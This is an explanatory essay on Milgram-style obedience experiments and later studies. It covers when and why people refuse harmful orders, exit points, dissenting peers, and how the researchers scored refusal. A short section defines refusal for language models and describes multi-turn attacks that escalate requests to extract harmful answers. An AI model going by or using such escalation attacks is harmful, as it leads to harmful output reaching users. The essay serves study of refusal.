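# What makes people refuse harmful orders and resist escalating pressure, and whether refusal can be trained in people and language models

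## How is resistance to authority studied, and how many people refuse?

Social psychologists use "resistance to authority" to mean refusing to do what someone in charge tells you to do. The best-known research on it uses obedience experiments, in which an authority, usually a researcher, tells a participant to do something that seems to hurt another person, and psychologists record whether the participant does it. Stanley Milgram ran the most famous series at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Other psychologists have since repeated, shortened and redesigned his method, partly because he deceived and badly frightened many participants.

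In every version of Milgram's experiment where the experimenter wanted people to go on, some participants stopped, though most people remember his work for how many obeyed. Nobody has fully explained why some stopped when others continued. It may have depended on when they first objected, who was beside them, their personalities, or whether they had refused something before. Knowing why might make it possible to teach refusal. Companies already try to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests.

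Refusal means openly declining to carry out or continue the act. Complaining while carrying on, as a great many of Milgram's participants did, does not count.

### Milgram's procedure

Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes a run with 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, Connecticut. They were postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each received $4.50 just for turning up.

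Each man met a second volunteer, a mild-mannered accountant of 47. The accountant was a confederate, someone who poses as a participant and follows the researcher's script. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, was also playing a part and was really a high school biology teacher. He had the two men draw slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the real participant always got that role. The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage.

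Back in the main room, the teacher sat down at a shock generator with 30 switches, which went from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner never received a shock, but the teacher got one at 45 volts to convince him that the machine worked.

The teacher read out pairs of words and then tested the learner on them. The learner answered by push-button and got about three wrong for every one right. For each mistake, the teacher had to announce the voltage and press a switch, moving up one switch each time. This is an escalation, a sequence in which each step is slightly worse than the last. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique used by salesmen, since someone who has just given 150 volts has little reason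 to balk at 165. They add that nobody has yet shown by experiment that this is why people went on.

The learner's protests depended on the version of the experiment. In the 1963 version, he made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and after that neither knocked nor answered. In most later versions, he protested aloud. Milgram's magazine article *The Perils of Obedience* lists a grunt at 75 volts, loud complaint at 120, a demand to be let out at 150 and an agonised scream at 285. *The Obedience Experiments* (Gibson, 2019) adds that he refused to answer at 300 volts and was silent from 345, which left teachers to suppose that he was unconscious or worse. Some versions added a heart condition. In the script for these, which the publisher Macmillan reproduces, the learner shouts at 150 volts that his heart is starting to bother him and that he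 refuses to go on. This is his first demand for release, and refusals tend to cluster at this point.

When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods, which were scripted instructions to continue, in a fixed order. The first was "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that did not work, he said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that it was "absolutely essential", and finally that the teacher had "no other choice". At each new hesitation he started again from the first prod. He also had stock replies for a teacher who asked about lasting injury or said that the learner wanted to stop.

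A teacher could end the session only by still refusing after the fourth prod. Milgram scored anyone who stopped before the thirtieth switch as defiant and anyone who pressed all 30 as obedient. In the best-known version with the heart condition, full obedience meant pressing the 450-volt switch three times, according to *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024).

Two participants from the magazine article show how strict this scoring is. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, said at 210 volts that she did not think they should continue. She answered each of the experimenter's replies, said that they had all come of their own free will, and would not touch the next switch, so Milgram counted her as refusing. Fred Prozi, who was about fifty and out of work, protested far more. He said at 180 volts that he was not going to kill the man, asked repeatedly who would take responsibility,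 and later begged the experimenter to check on the learner. Milgram still counted him as obedient because he went to 450 volts.

In the 1963 study, 26 of the 40 men (65%) continued to the highest shock. The other 14 refused, all after the learner had pounded on the wall. Many in both groups sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 laughed nervously. They could have refused without penalty, since they would keep the money whatever they did and the experimenter had no means of punishing them.

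### The pooled count

The 65% figure comes from one of Milgram's 23 conditions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, leaving out two in which continuing meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts, and the other 417, a majority, stopped earlier.

Not all of the 417 refused an order, though. In three of the conditions, nobody told the teacher to raise the voltage, so he could stay at a low level. Only 12 of the 100 people in these conditions reached the top voltage. Without them, 311 of 640 people, or 48.6%, reached it. Gibson finds a similar majority of defiant participants in the conditions in Milgram's 1974 book, but warns against giving this majority too much weight. Milgram chose his variations to push obedience up or down, so the average depends on which ones he ran. In the standard set-up, most people still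 obeyed.

The differences between conditions are more informative than the average. Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features of the conditions and found that eight made a reliable difference. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature matters while holding the others constant.

| Factor | Conditions compared | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Directiveness | Experimenter orders higher shocks / leaves the level open | 49% / 12% |
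| Consistency | Experimenters agree, or there is only one / two contradict each other | 44% / 20% |
| Legitimacy | A researcher is in charge / an apparent fellow participant is | 44% / 38% |
| Group pressure to disobey | No rebels / two fellow teachers refuse | 46% / 10% |
| Experimenter's distance | Stays in the room / leaves | 46% / 33% |
| Indirectness | Participant presses the switch / someone else presses it | 41% / 93% |
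| Intimacy | Learner is a stranger / a friend or relative | 44% / 15% |
| Proximity | Learner in the next room, no voice / voice / same room / teacher holds his hand to the plate | 65% / 63% / 40% / 30% |

These percentages don't adjust for other differences between the conditions, and the regression, which does, sometimes gives a different result. 65% of women obeyed, against 42% of everyone else, but Milgram tested women only in the standard set-up, where men obeyed at about the same rate. The difference between the sexes disappears once the analysis accounts for the set-up. The regression also gives an odd result for legitimacy. With the other features held constant, people were *more* likely to go to the end when an apparent fellow participant was in charge. Haslam and colleagues suspect a statistical accident, since only two conditions bear on the question and in one of them nobody ordered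 higher shocks.

Milgram added conditions as ideas came to him rather than designing them as a single experiment, with 40 people in most and only 20 in five. Four of the eight factors (consistency, group pressure to disobey, indirectness and intimacy) rest on one condition each, so the regression cannot separate their effects from anything else peculiar to those sessions. In the friends-and-relatives condition, for example, 17 of 20 teachers stopped. The natural reading is that they may have stopped because they cared about the learner, but the learners were also ordinary volunteers whom staff had quickly coached in how to react, while the other conditions used a practised actor. Milgram left this condition out of his book, and Russell thinks he feared what critics of his ethics would say.

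The number of people counted as fully obedient depends on how researchers score a session. In Gibson's table, which follows Milgram's book, nobody went to the end when two experimenters contradicted each other. Haslam and colleagues score the second part of the same two-part session and find that 4 of 20 participants went to the end.

### What were people obeying?

Participants who realised the shocks were fake had no harmful order to refuse. Milgram thought few of them did, and when he asked the men in his 1963 run how painful the last shocks had been, their average answer was 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Critics have doubted this from the start, and Haslam and colleagues accept that many participants seem to have been sceptical and that Milgram's own notes describe some conditions as hard to take seriously. They also report that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, so the pressure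 varied between participants in ways the published procedure doesn't describe. Russell reviewed the same criticisms and concludes that the experiments were highly unethical but remain valid.

Another difficulty is that even fully obedient participants often broke the experiment's rules. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of recordings of 136 sessions from four conditions close to the standard one. Teachers were supposed to follow five steps for each shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch, and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed all five every time. They skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Participants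 who later refused skipped or spoiled a step in 30.6% of their sequences before they stopped.

The "obedient" participants were therefore worse at following instructions than those who ended up defying the experimenter. Timing may explain some of the gap, because participants broke more rules as the screams grew louder, and those who went to the end sat through more screams. The gap still counts against the idea that the obedient participants continued out of respect for orderly science. We can't tell from the tapes whether they broke the rules out of panic, haste or a wish not to hear the screams.

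### Later methods

Researchers can no longer put people through Milgram's full procedure, so they usually stop at the tenth switch, 150 volts. Grzyb and Doliński did this in Poland with 40 people, half of whom expected to swap places with the learner afterwards. The prospect of revenge made no measurable difference, and 35 of the 40 pressed all ten switches. That rate of 87.5% is not comparable with Milgram's 65%, because the session ends at the point where many of his participants began to resist. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), from Grzyb and Doliński's university, still uses Milgram's set-up.

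Other psychologists have studied resistance without a shock machine. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Seventy percent refused at some point.

Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues then devised a task with no victim in the building. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, describe the version they ran with 600 students at the University of Palermo, 100 in each of six conditions. In the control condition, a student arrives alone for a study of persuasive writing. The experimenter says he researches sensory deprivation. He says his last participants spent 24 hours cut off from sight and sound and suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that he did not let some of them leave when they asked. He now wants to run the study again for 72 hours.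 He admits to being a little worried but says he cares more about his career than about anyone's safety. He wants the student to write an enthusiastic message for the university newspaper to attract recruits, and he does not plan to tell them about the risks.

The experimenter leaves the student alone for two minutes to think, then comes back and points to a computer. The instructions on the screen tell the student to use at least one of four adjectives, including "exciting", and not to mention any bad effects. The student either writes or refuses. Scoring is simple because there are no prods or escalation, and a single "no" counts as refusal. The drawback is that no victim is present, since anyone harmed would be a stranger, later on.

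In the control condition, 21% refused. The original study, at a Dutch university, had similar results. It also let students report the experimenter by ticking a box on an ethics committee's form and putting the form in a mailbox. Of the 149 students, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him.

*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) used real shocks. Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, recruited 180 volunteers in pairs, and both members of each pair were genuine participants. They signed their consent forms in front of each other, chose who would go first or let a coin decide, and swapped roles halfway through. The "victim" sat with electrodes on one hand. Caspar had adjusted the current beforehand so that it was mildly painful but bearable. The "agent" sat in another room and watched the hand on a screen, where a muscle twitch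 showed that each shock had arrived.

On each of 96 trials, the agent heard an order through headphones and then pressed one of two buttons. The order was "give a shock" on 64 trials and "don't give a shock" on the other 32. The current did not rise from trial to trial. Because each agent made many decisions, Caspar could measure how often people refused as well as whether they did. This suits brain imaging, which needs more than one decision per person.

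Caspar calls the method entirely transparent, and it is more open than Milgram's, but participants did not know everything. The orders were recordings, made in several takes with background noise to pass for live speech. In three of the six variants, participants also heard a false explanation that the study was checking brain activity during button-pressing, and they wore electrodes on their fingers to make this believable. The harm was real, and agents who pressed the shock button could see it happen.

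Caspar designed her experiment to get people to refuse. In her earlier experiments only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed, too few to study, so she kept the experimenter out of the room and made orders to shock twice as common as orders not to. Afterwards, 108 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed, ranging from 8 of 30 in one variant to 24 of 30 in two others. Those who had heard a purpose refused 20% of the orders to shock, against 43% for those who had not. A payment of five cents per shock also cut refusals, from 45% to 25%. The design partly explains her overall rate of about 60%. Her order was also milder than Milgram's. Of the 70 people who explained why they had obeyed, 17 said the pain was tolerable, which seems a reasonable point.

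The refusal rate varied widely between studies. It was about one in eight in the Polish study, one in five in the writing task, one in three in Milgram's first published run and well over half in Caspar's laboratory. The studies differed in what people were asked to do, who the victims were and how much pressure people faced. Comparing conditions within the same experiment is therefore safer, and most of what psychologists know about refusal comes from such comparisons.

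### Why asking people is not enough

In two studies, far more people said they would refuse than actually did, so asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for running the experiment, though it is much easier. In one of Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's six conditions, a hundred students read a detailed account of the writing task, and 86% said they would refuse. In the laboratory, 21% did. The researchers had assigned students to the two conditions at random, so there is little reason to think one group was braver than the other. The gap was similar in the Dutch study, where 77% of those who faced the experimenter obeyed, but only 4% of a separate group of 138 predicted that they would.

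People are no better at predicting what others will do. Milgram asked 14 Yale psychology students to estimate how many of 100 Americans would go to 450 volts. Their estimates averaged 1.2, and the highest was 3. Psychiatrists predicted that about one in a thousand people would go that far.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo give two reasons for caution about their own comparison. Asking people "What would you do?" may itself suggest to them that something is wrong and that a good person would object. The experimenter may also have come across in the room as a likeable man who needed a favour, which a written account does not convey. Both points are reasonable and may account for part of the 65-point gap. They also help to explain why people predict badly, since someone reading a written account does not face the person they would have to refuse. A study that measures only what people say they would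 do is therefore weak evidence about what they will do.

### Correlations and odds ratios

A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measurements follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 (a perfect relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect relation in which both rise together). Caspar compared how often the first agent in each pair refused with how often the partner refused after they swapped roles, and found *r* = 0.51. Squaring that gives 0.26, so about a quarter of the variation in the second agents' refusals is associated with how often their partners had refused. The correlation doesn't show why, since the second agents had just been in the role that receives shocks and may have been repaying their partners' restraint or returning the shocks.

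An odds ratio compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In one condition of the Palermo study, the experimenter added a selfish second demand, that anyone who wrote the message also attend a series of long meetings. In that condition 59% refused, so the odds of refusal were 59 to 41, or 1.44. In the control condition 21% refused, so the odds were 21 to 79, or 0.27. The ratio of the two is about 5.4. (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo report 5.8, after adjusting for differences in personality.) The percentage who refused was 2.8 times as high, not 5.4 times, because the ratio compares odds rather than percentages.

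### Language models

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text one small piece at a time. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A reply counts as a refusal if it openly declines the request and withholds what the user asked for, so a warning followed by the harmful instructions does not count. In a multi-turn attack, the user tries to get a harmful answer over several messages, often by starting with an innocent request and asking for a little more each time.

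## When do people who refuse stop, and does an easy way out help?

People who refused to go on in Milgram's experiments were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be let out. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) combined eight of the conditions and found this pattern in each. The conditions with the lowest obedience also had the most refusals at 150 volts. Refusals at other voltages did not vary with obedience in this way.

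Refusals did not increase steadily as the voltage rose and the learner's complaints turned into screams. Packer argues that refusers thought the learner had a right to end the experiment, and that this right outranked the experimenter's orders. A grunt at 75 volts only shows that the shocks hurt, which the experimenter had already said they would, but when the learner demands to be let out, he withdraws his consent. Packer adds that the finding may matter for the treatment of prisoners, presumably because a prisoner has no such right, so his guards never face a withdrawal of consent that might prompt them to stop.

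### A worked example

In Experiment 5, one of the versions in which the learner mentions a heart condition, seven of the 40 men had refused by the 150-volt point, a third of the way along the switches. Seven more refused later, so half of the refusals had come by 150 volts. The other 26 men pressed the last switch, which is 79% of the 33 who went past 150 volts. Jerry Burger, a psychologist who repeated part of this experiment in 2006, relies on that percentage in *Replicating Milgram* (2009).

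The results of Experiment 5 could come about even if passing 150 volts had no effect on anyone, so they don't establish that objecting early makes people refuse, or that letting the 150-volt moment pass makes someone likely to continue to the end. Suppose that 26 of the 40 men would never have refused, seven would refuse as soon as the learner asked to leave at 150 volts, and the other seven would refuse only after something worse. Then 33 men would pass 150 volts and 26 would finish, exactly as in the experiment, although nobody had become more obedient. The men who remained would be more willing to continue, on average, because the early refusers had left.

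The 79% is also bound to be higher than the overall 65%, because it divides the same 26 men by 33 instead of 40. Passing 150 volts did not make later refusal especially rare. Of the 40 men, 7 (17.5%) refused during the first ten switches, and 7 of the remaining 33 (21%) refused during the next twenty.

Milgram's 1963 study is a useful comparison because the learner protested only twice, by pounding on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, and was silent afterwards. Milgram lists where each of the 14 refusers stopped, so we can calculate what share of the remaining men refused at each step.

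| Highest shock given | Men who got this far | Refused the next shock | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 volts | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 315 volts | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| 330 volts | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| 345 volts | 29 | 1 | 3% |
| 360 volts | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 375 volts | 27 | 1 | 4% |
| 390 to 435 volts | 26 | 0 | 0% |

All 40 men in the 1963 study gave the first 20 shocks. Nine of the 14 refusals then came straight after the two shocks at which the learner pounded on the wall, so 150 volts is probably not special in itself. The learner stops cooperating both at 150 volts in Experiment 5, when he says he won't go on, and at 300 volts in the 1963 study, when he no longer answers. That fits Packer's explanation fairly well, although pounding on a wall is a less clear message than asking to leave.

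The share refusing then falls, even though a silent learner ought to be more alarming than a noisy one. The people inclined to refuse may have already stopped, or each further shock may have made it harder to stop. Neither the table nor Packer's analysis can show which explanation is right. To find out whether early objection causes refusal, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to object early and see whether more of them stopped than the others.

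The men in Experiment 5 had a strong reason to stop at 150 volts, while the men in the 1963 study had none until 300, yet 14 of 40 refused in each. The earlier protest seems to have made some people refuse sooner without making more people refuse. Stopping at 150 volts instead of 300 would still have spared a real learner about ten shocks. The groups were small and the two versions differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

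### How refusers object

Milgram's scoring records where people stopped but not what they said along the way, so researchers have gone back to his tape recordings. Matthew Hollander, then a doctoral student in sociology, transcribed the sessions of 117 participants from several versions of the experiment and identified six ways of resisting. Jarrett (2015) describes them in *The six forms of resistance shown by participants*.

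Three of the six forms of resistance were indirect. Participants fell silent or hesitated, cursed (often when the learner cried out), or laughed after the experimenter told them to go on. Counting laughter as resistance is controversial, since some earlier commentators took it as a sign of sadism. Hollander thinks these participants laughed to show that they could cope with a difficult situation. The other three forms were open. Participants spoke to the learner, for instance to ask whether he was happy to continue. They pressed the experimenter by asking whether they really had to go on or by telling him that the learner was in pain. Or they said that they did not want to continue, which Hollander calls a "stop try".

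Most people used the indirect forms of resistance, whether or not they eventually refused. Hollander thinks they were stalling in the hope that the experimenter would end the session. Only people who later refused spoke to the learner, in effect letting him decide whether to continue. Of the refusers, 98% made at least one stop try, compared with 19% of those who finished.

Part of that gap follows from what refusing means, since it is hard to refuse without saying that you want to stop. The 19% is more informative, because it means that nearly one in five of the people who went to the end had told the experimenter they did not want to continue. Those who went to the end also had longer sessions than those who refused, and so more chances to object. The percentages cover whole sessions, so they don't show whether refusers began objecting earlier.

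Kaposi and Sumeghy (*Political Psychology*, 2026) found that eventual refusers also broke fewer of the memory test's rules before they stopped. Finishers sat through more of the screaming, which might explain the difference, but Robbins gives figures in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that partly answer this objection. When the learner protested, finishers read the next question over his voice 28.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% for eventual refusers. Finishers did this more often at every protest, so the gap remains when the groups are compared at the same point in the script.

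Seven of the refusers broke no rules at all before they stopped. The finishers also left out the voltage announcement more often, a step Milgram had included to remind people how strong the shocks were becoming. Robbins takes this to mean that they had stopped telling themselves what they were doing. That is plausible, though Petrova reports that Kaposi and Sumeghy are more cautious about motives. Talking over the learner may also have made it easier to ignore his demand to be let out, and according to Packer, that demand is what moves people to refuse.

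The experimenter rarely corrected any of this. Kaposi had earlier studied what the experimenter did in 140 recorded sessions, and he describes the results in The Open University's *‘Please continue’*. "Please continue" was by far the most common of the four prods and almost always worked. In one session, a woman gave a shock of 405 volts to a learner who had stopped screaming, read out the next question, got no answer and wondered aloud whether he was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and after a silence she announced 420 volts and pressed the switch.

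Arguments worked much less well for the experimenter. When he tried to reason with people, they tended to leave at once, and Kaposi says they always left when they thought he was being rude. The fourth and last prod, that the participant had "no other choice", never persuaded anyone. But the experimenter used it only after the first three had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most determined to stop. The same is probably true of the people he argued with. Robbins therefore overstates the result in describing it as people obeying everything except orders, and we can't conclude that a blunter experimenter would have got less obedience from everyone.

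The experimenter did not always follow the script. Gibson found three sessions in which a participant tried to refuse and the experimenter left the room, apparently to speak to the learner. Whether an objection ended the session depended partly on how the experimenter responded.

### Did they stop for the learner or for themselves?

Navarick (2012), in *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm*, thinks refusers left to escape their own distress rather than to defend the learner's rights. His model has three stages. First, the setting becomes unpleasant because the participant associates it with the learner's suffering. Then something happens that makes stopping a real option, which he calls a decision point. Finally, the participant chooses between an immediate benefit, such as relief from the distress, and later ones. Moral judgement may add to the distress but has little other effect.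 Navarick quotes Andre Modigliani and François Rochat, who similarly wrote in 1995 that participants mainly wanted to "alter or escape the unpleasant situation".

His best evidence is what refusers did after they stopped. Philip Zimbardo once asked Milgram whether any of them had gone to help the learner, or had at least asked the experimenter to do so. According to Zimbardo, Milgram answered, "Not one, not ever!" We might expect someone who had stopped for the learner's sake to check that he was alive. But this is Zimbardo's recollection of a conversation, not a count from the recordings. Fear of an angry learner could also have kept people in their seats, although Navarick points out that this would not explain why they did not ask the experimenter to check on him.

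Packer's results seem to conflict with Navarick's account, because distress should grow as the screams get worse, yet refusals did not increase. But the most easily distressed people may have stopped at 150 volts, leaving only those who could bear the later screams. Hollander's finding that refusers spoke to the learner is harder to explain by escape alone. My guess is that both motives were present, often in the same person, but these studies cannot measure how much each contributed.

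The disagreement matters in practice. If people refuse mainly to escape something unpleasant, making it easier to leave should lead more people to refuse, including some who never reach a moral judgement.

### Does a right to leave help?

The simplest exit is telling people that they may stop, which modern researchers must do for ethical reasons. Burger repeated Experiment 5 with 70 adults, some of whom first saw another person refuse. Clinical psychologists screened out volunteers whom the stress might harm, and the sample shock was 15 volts instead of 45. According to Relias Media's *Comparing two studies*, the researchers told participants at least three times, twice in writing, that they could leave at any time and still receive their $50.

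Burger ended every session once he knew what the participant would do after the 150-volt shock. In the base group, which saw nobody refuse, 70% were prepared to go on (Bai, 2008, *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever*). In Milgram's Experiment 5, 82.5% (33 of 40) went on. Burger considers his rate only slightly lower.

He chose 150 volts because 79% of the people who passed it in Experiment 5 finished. If the same share of his own participants who passed it had finished, about 55% of the base group would have reached 450 volts (0.70 × 0.79), compared with Milgram's 65%. This estimate assumes that people who continue after repeated reminders that they can leave are like those who continued without them. They might be more committed, or they might remember the reminders once the screaming starts. The 79% also comes from only one version of the script.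 In the 1963 study, which used another, all 40 men passed 150 volts and 65% finished.

The Polish experiment in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* had much the same safeguards. Participants were told at least three times, including in writing, that they could withdraw and keep their pay of 100 złoty. In the standard group, 36 of 40 (90%) still pressed all ten switches. In a second group, who taught the learner the material before testing him, 31 of 40 (77.5%) did so. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the second group needed more prods.

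This experiment also left out the learner's final cry demanding to be released. Its participants therefore had a formal right to stop but never heard the demand at which Milgram's refusers most often stopped. Only 10% of the standard group refused, compared with 30% of Burger's base group. The two studies took place in different countries and used different versions of the script, so the missing cry may not be the reason, but the difference is in the direction Packer's analysis predicts.

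The writing task gave people the same right. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo had each student sign a form saying that they could withdraw at any time without losing money, and the experimenter paid them their €4 before explaining what he wanted. When he made the request, he did not remind them that they could stop, and 79% of those in the control condition wrote the dishonest message. With a psychologist pointing at a computer and waiting, the students were probably not thinking about a form they had signed some minutes earlier.

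A reminder at the moment of the request might work better. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023), Götz, Mitschke and Eder asked people to shred bugs in a secretly altered coffee grinder. They ordered one group to do it and reminded the other that the choice was theirs. Participants in both groups heard several prods if they declined. People were more willing to kill the bugs when ordered to. But neither group received both an order and a reminder, as Burger's participants did, so the experiment can't show how much a reminder would achieve alongside an order.

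These studies show that most people will go on to 150 volts, or write the message, when the only consequence of leaving would be an awkward conversation. None of the studies compared people who knew they could leave with otherwise similar people who didn't know this, so obedience might have been even higher without the assurances.

That conversation may be the main obstacle. Milgram thought participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they quit to the experimenter's face. A 2024 analysis by Künstler, cited in *Becoming a teacher*, divides Milgram's conditions by whether stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter. An average of 54.61% of participants went to the end when it did, compared with 11.25% when it did not.

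This large difference suggests that an exit helps much more if people can use it without confronting anyone. But Milgram did not design his conditions to test this. In some of them, nobody ordered the teacher to raise the voltage, so he may have kept it low for that reason rather than because leaving was easy. A cleaner test would give all participants the same orders and give half of them a button that let them end the session without speaking to the experimenter.

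### Does a moment to decide help?

People have the right to leave throughout the session, which may be why using it never becomes urgent. An exit point is a moment when stopping is easier or more clearly called for, such as when the learner demands to be released at 150 volts. The obvious way to create one is to pause the session and ask people whether they want to take part.

Navarick describes a massacre by Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit made up mostly of middle-aged men from the Hamburg area. In July 1942, the men assembled at dawn in the Polish town of Józefów. Their commander told them that they were to kill the town's Jewish residents, and said that any of the older men who did not want to take part could step forward. Only about 10 to 12 of almost 500 did. The battalion shot at least 1,500 people that day.

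More men stopped after the killing began. The historian Christopher Browning, whose account Navarick follows, estimates that 10 to 20% of those in the firing squads quit at some point. A few asked to be excused after a doctor showed them how to shoot, and most of the others asked after killing at least one person. Those who could not bear it usually stopped early. Their commanders tolerated this, and the men had little difficulty getting excused.

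Very few men took the exit that the commander offered openly and in advance, but several times that proportion found their own way out later. The two percentages describe different groups, because not everyone served in a firing squad. The offer was also formally for older men, and taking it meant stepping out in front of the whole battalion with no time to think. Navarick's explanation is that the men had not yet experienced the distress that later drove some of them to stop. An exit offered before people understand what they are about to do may not help them much.

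The massacre also shows the limits of the 150-volt finding. Milgram's learner had agreed to take part and could withdraw that agreement, whereas the victims at Józefów had never agreed to anything. Navarick notes that there was no point at which a change in the victims' position could have made the policemen reconsider. About a month later, the battalion killed some 1,700 people at Lomazy. By then the commanders had taken steps to reduce defiance, and nobody withdrew. The men may also have become used to killing, so we can't attribute the change to the loss of an easy exit alone.

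In the writing task, students had their two minutes alone after they had heard everything. This was a fairly easy way out by the standards of obedience experiments, but only 21% of the control group refused, so time to think was not enough for most of them. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo gave everyone the same two minutes, so we don't know whether fewer would have refused without that time.

The second demand gave people a selfish reason to refuse, because anyone who wrote the message would also have to attend long meetings with the people it recruited. This had a much larger effect and raised refusal to 59%. The harm to the future volunteers was the same as before, so it can't explain the extra refusals.

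Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest that the students were playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then treating the other person as they treat you. On their account, the students refused because the experimenter had treated them unfairly by asking for one favour and then trying to get two. A simpler explanation is that the meetings sounded tedious. One student said that the research was useful and that avoiding the meetings was the only reason for refusing. Some of the others may have disliked the original request all along and welcomed an excuse that was easier to give than a moral one.

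The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the second demand was a surprise, an inconvenience and a sign that the experimenter was selfish. It would help to know how many students refuse to attend long meetings for a study that has nothing wrong with it. The result is a little discouraging for anyone hoping to encourage principled refusal, because a personal inconvenience moved about 38 students in every hundred whom a danger to other people had not. But the volunteers would have been just as safe whatever the students' reason for refusing.

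### Small steps and limits set in advance

When people learn what they will have to do may matter too. The students in the two-demand condition knew about the meetings before they started writing, whereas Milgram's participants learned what they had agreed to gradually, as they moved from one switch to the next.

According to the foot-in-the-door argument, someone who would never have agreed to give 450 volts can reach it because no step looks much worse than the last. The first shock is so weak that it amounts to telling the learner he has made a mistake. Milgram also began with a practice list on which the learner made seven mistakes, so each teacher had already gone up to 105 volts once before starting again at 15.

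Nobody refused at any of the first 20 switches in the 1963 study, which fits this argument. The refusals at 150 volts also fit it, though less obviously. The shock increases there by the same amount as at other switches, but what the learner says changes more, and that is where people stop. Gradual increases may keep people going only while nothing else changes.

But obedience doesn't require small steps. The writing task was a single request, and most students complied. Battalion 101 had been guarding and deporting prisoners when its orders changed abruptly to mass murder. These cases differ from Milgram's experiment in too many ways to show whether a graded series makes obedience *more* likely. To test that, researchers need to ask some people to give a severe shock straight away and have others work up to the same shock, with everything else unchanged.

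If small steps do carry people along, one defence would be to decide on a stopping point before the first step. A teacher might resolve at the start to go no higher than 120 volts, or to stop as soon as the learner asked to. He could then compare each new switch with that decision as well as with the switch he had just pressed. A right to leave, by contrast, permits someone to stop without fixing when, and an exit point depends on something happening during the session.

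None of the experiments above asked participants to set such a limit, so they provide no direct evidence that it would work, but they do give some reason for doubt. Most of the students who only read about the writing task said that they would refuse, and most of those who faced the experimenter did not, so people who plan to refuse may not do so when actually asked. The participants who made a stop try and then finished had even told the experimenter to his face that they wanted to stop, but a few polite words were enough to keep them going. A limit would probably have to be one that other people knew about and could enforce, such as an agreement that the session ends when the learner asks to leave, whatever the teacher or the experimenter wants.

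## Does seeing someone else refuse help?

Someone who wants to stop may find it easier when another person in the room has already stopped. The oldest evidence for this comes from studies of conformity, which means going along with peers rather than with someone in charge.

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed small groups a line and asked which of three other lines matched it. The right answer was obvious. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The others were confederates who had agreed to give the same wrong answer on some trials, and most of them answered first. Many participants went along with the wrong answer. FORRT's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, attributes this to a wish to avoid rejection and preserve harmony, and adds that even one ally could weaken the pressure.

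An ally might help by confirming what the participant sees, or simply because the participant is no longer the only person disagreeing. Vernon Allen and John Levine studied allies who were poor sources of information. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, people were more willing to contradict the majority when one other person did so, even if that person's answer was also wrong. An ally in thick glasses also helped, although the glasses gave people some reason to doubt his eyesight. Neither ally provided much evidence about the right answer, so at least part of the benefit must come from not being the only one to disagree.

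Seeing someone else refuse may help less against an authority than against a group. In Asch's experiment, the pressure comes from everyone agreeing, so one dissenter is enough to break it. In an obedience experiment, the pressure comes from the experimenter, who can repeat his order no matter how many people have refused to continue.

### Obedience experiments with a dissenter

Milgram tested this by using three teachers instead of one. Two were confederates. One read out the word pairs and the other told the learner whether he was right, while the real participant pressed the switches. All three carried on up to 150 volts, when the learner made his first vehement protest. The first confederate then said that he would not continue because of the learner's complaints. The experimenter insisted, but the confederate went to sit in another part of the room, and the participant had to take over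 the reading. After 210 volts the second confederate refused as well. He said he would answer any questions but was "not willing to shock that man against his will", and he also moved away. The participant was now alone at the machine, with the experimenter telling him to go on.

Of the 40 participants, 36 refused at some point, compared with 14 of 40 in the ordinary version.

Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers later found a similar effect in the Netherlands by ordering participants to make stressful remarks, rather than give shocks, to someone taking a test for a job. According to Miller's *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, Meeus and Raaijmakers regarded electric shock as an archaic form of violence and wanted a method closer to the harm people do under orders outside the laboratory. More than 90% of participants obeyed in the basic version. Two rebelling peers reduced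 obedience by about as much as they had in Milgram's experiment.

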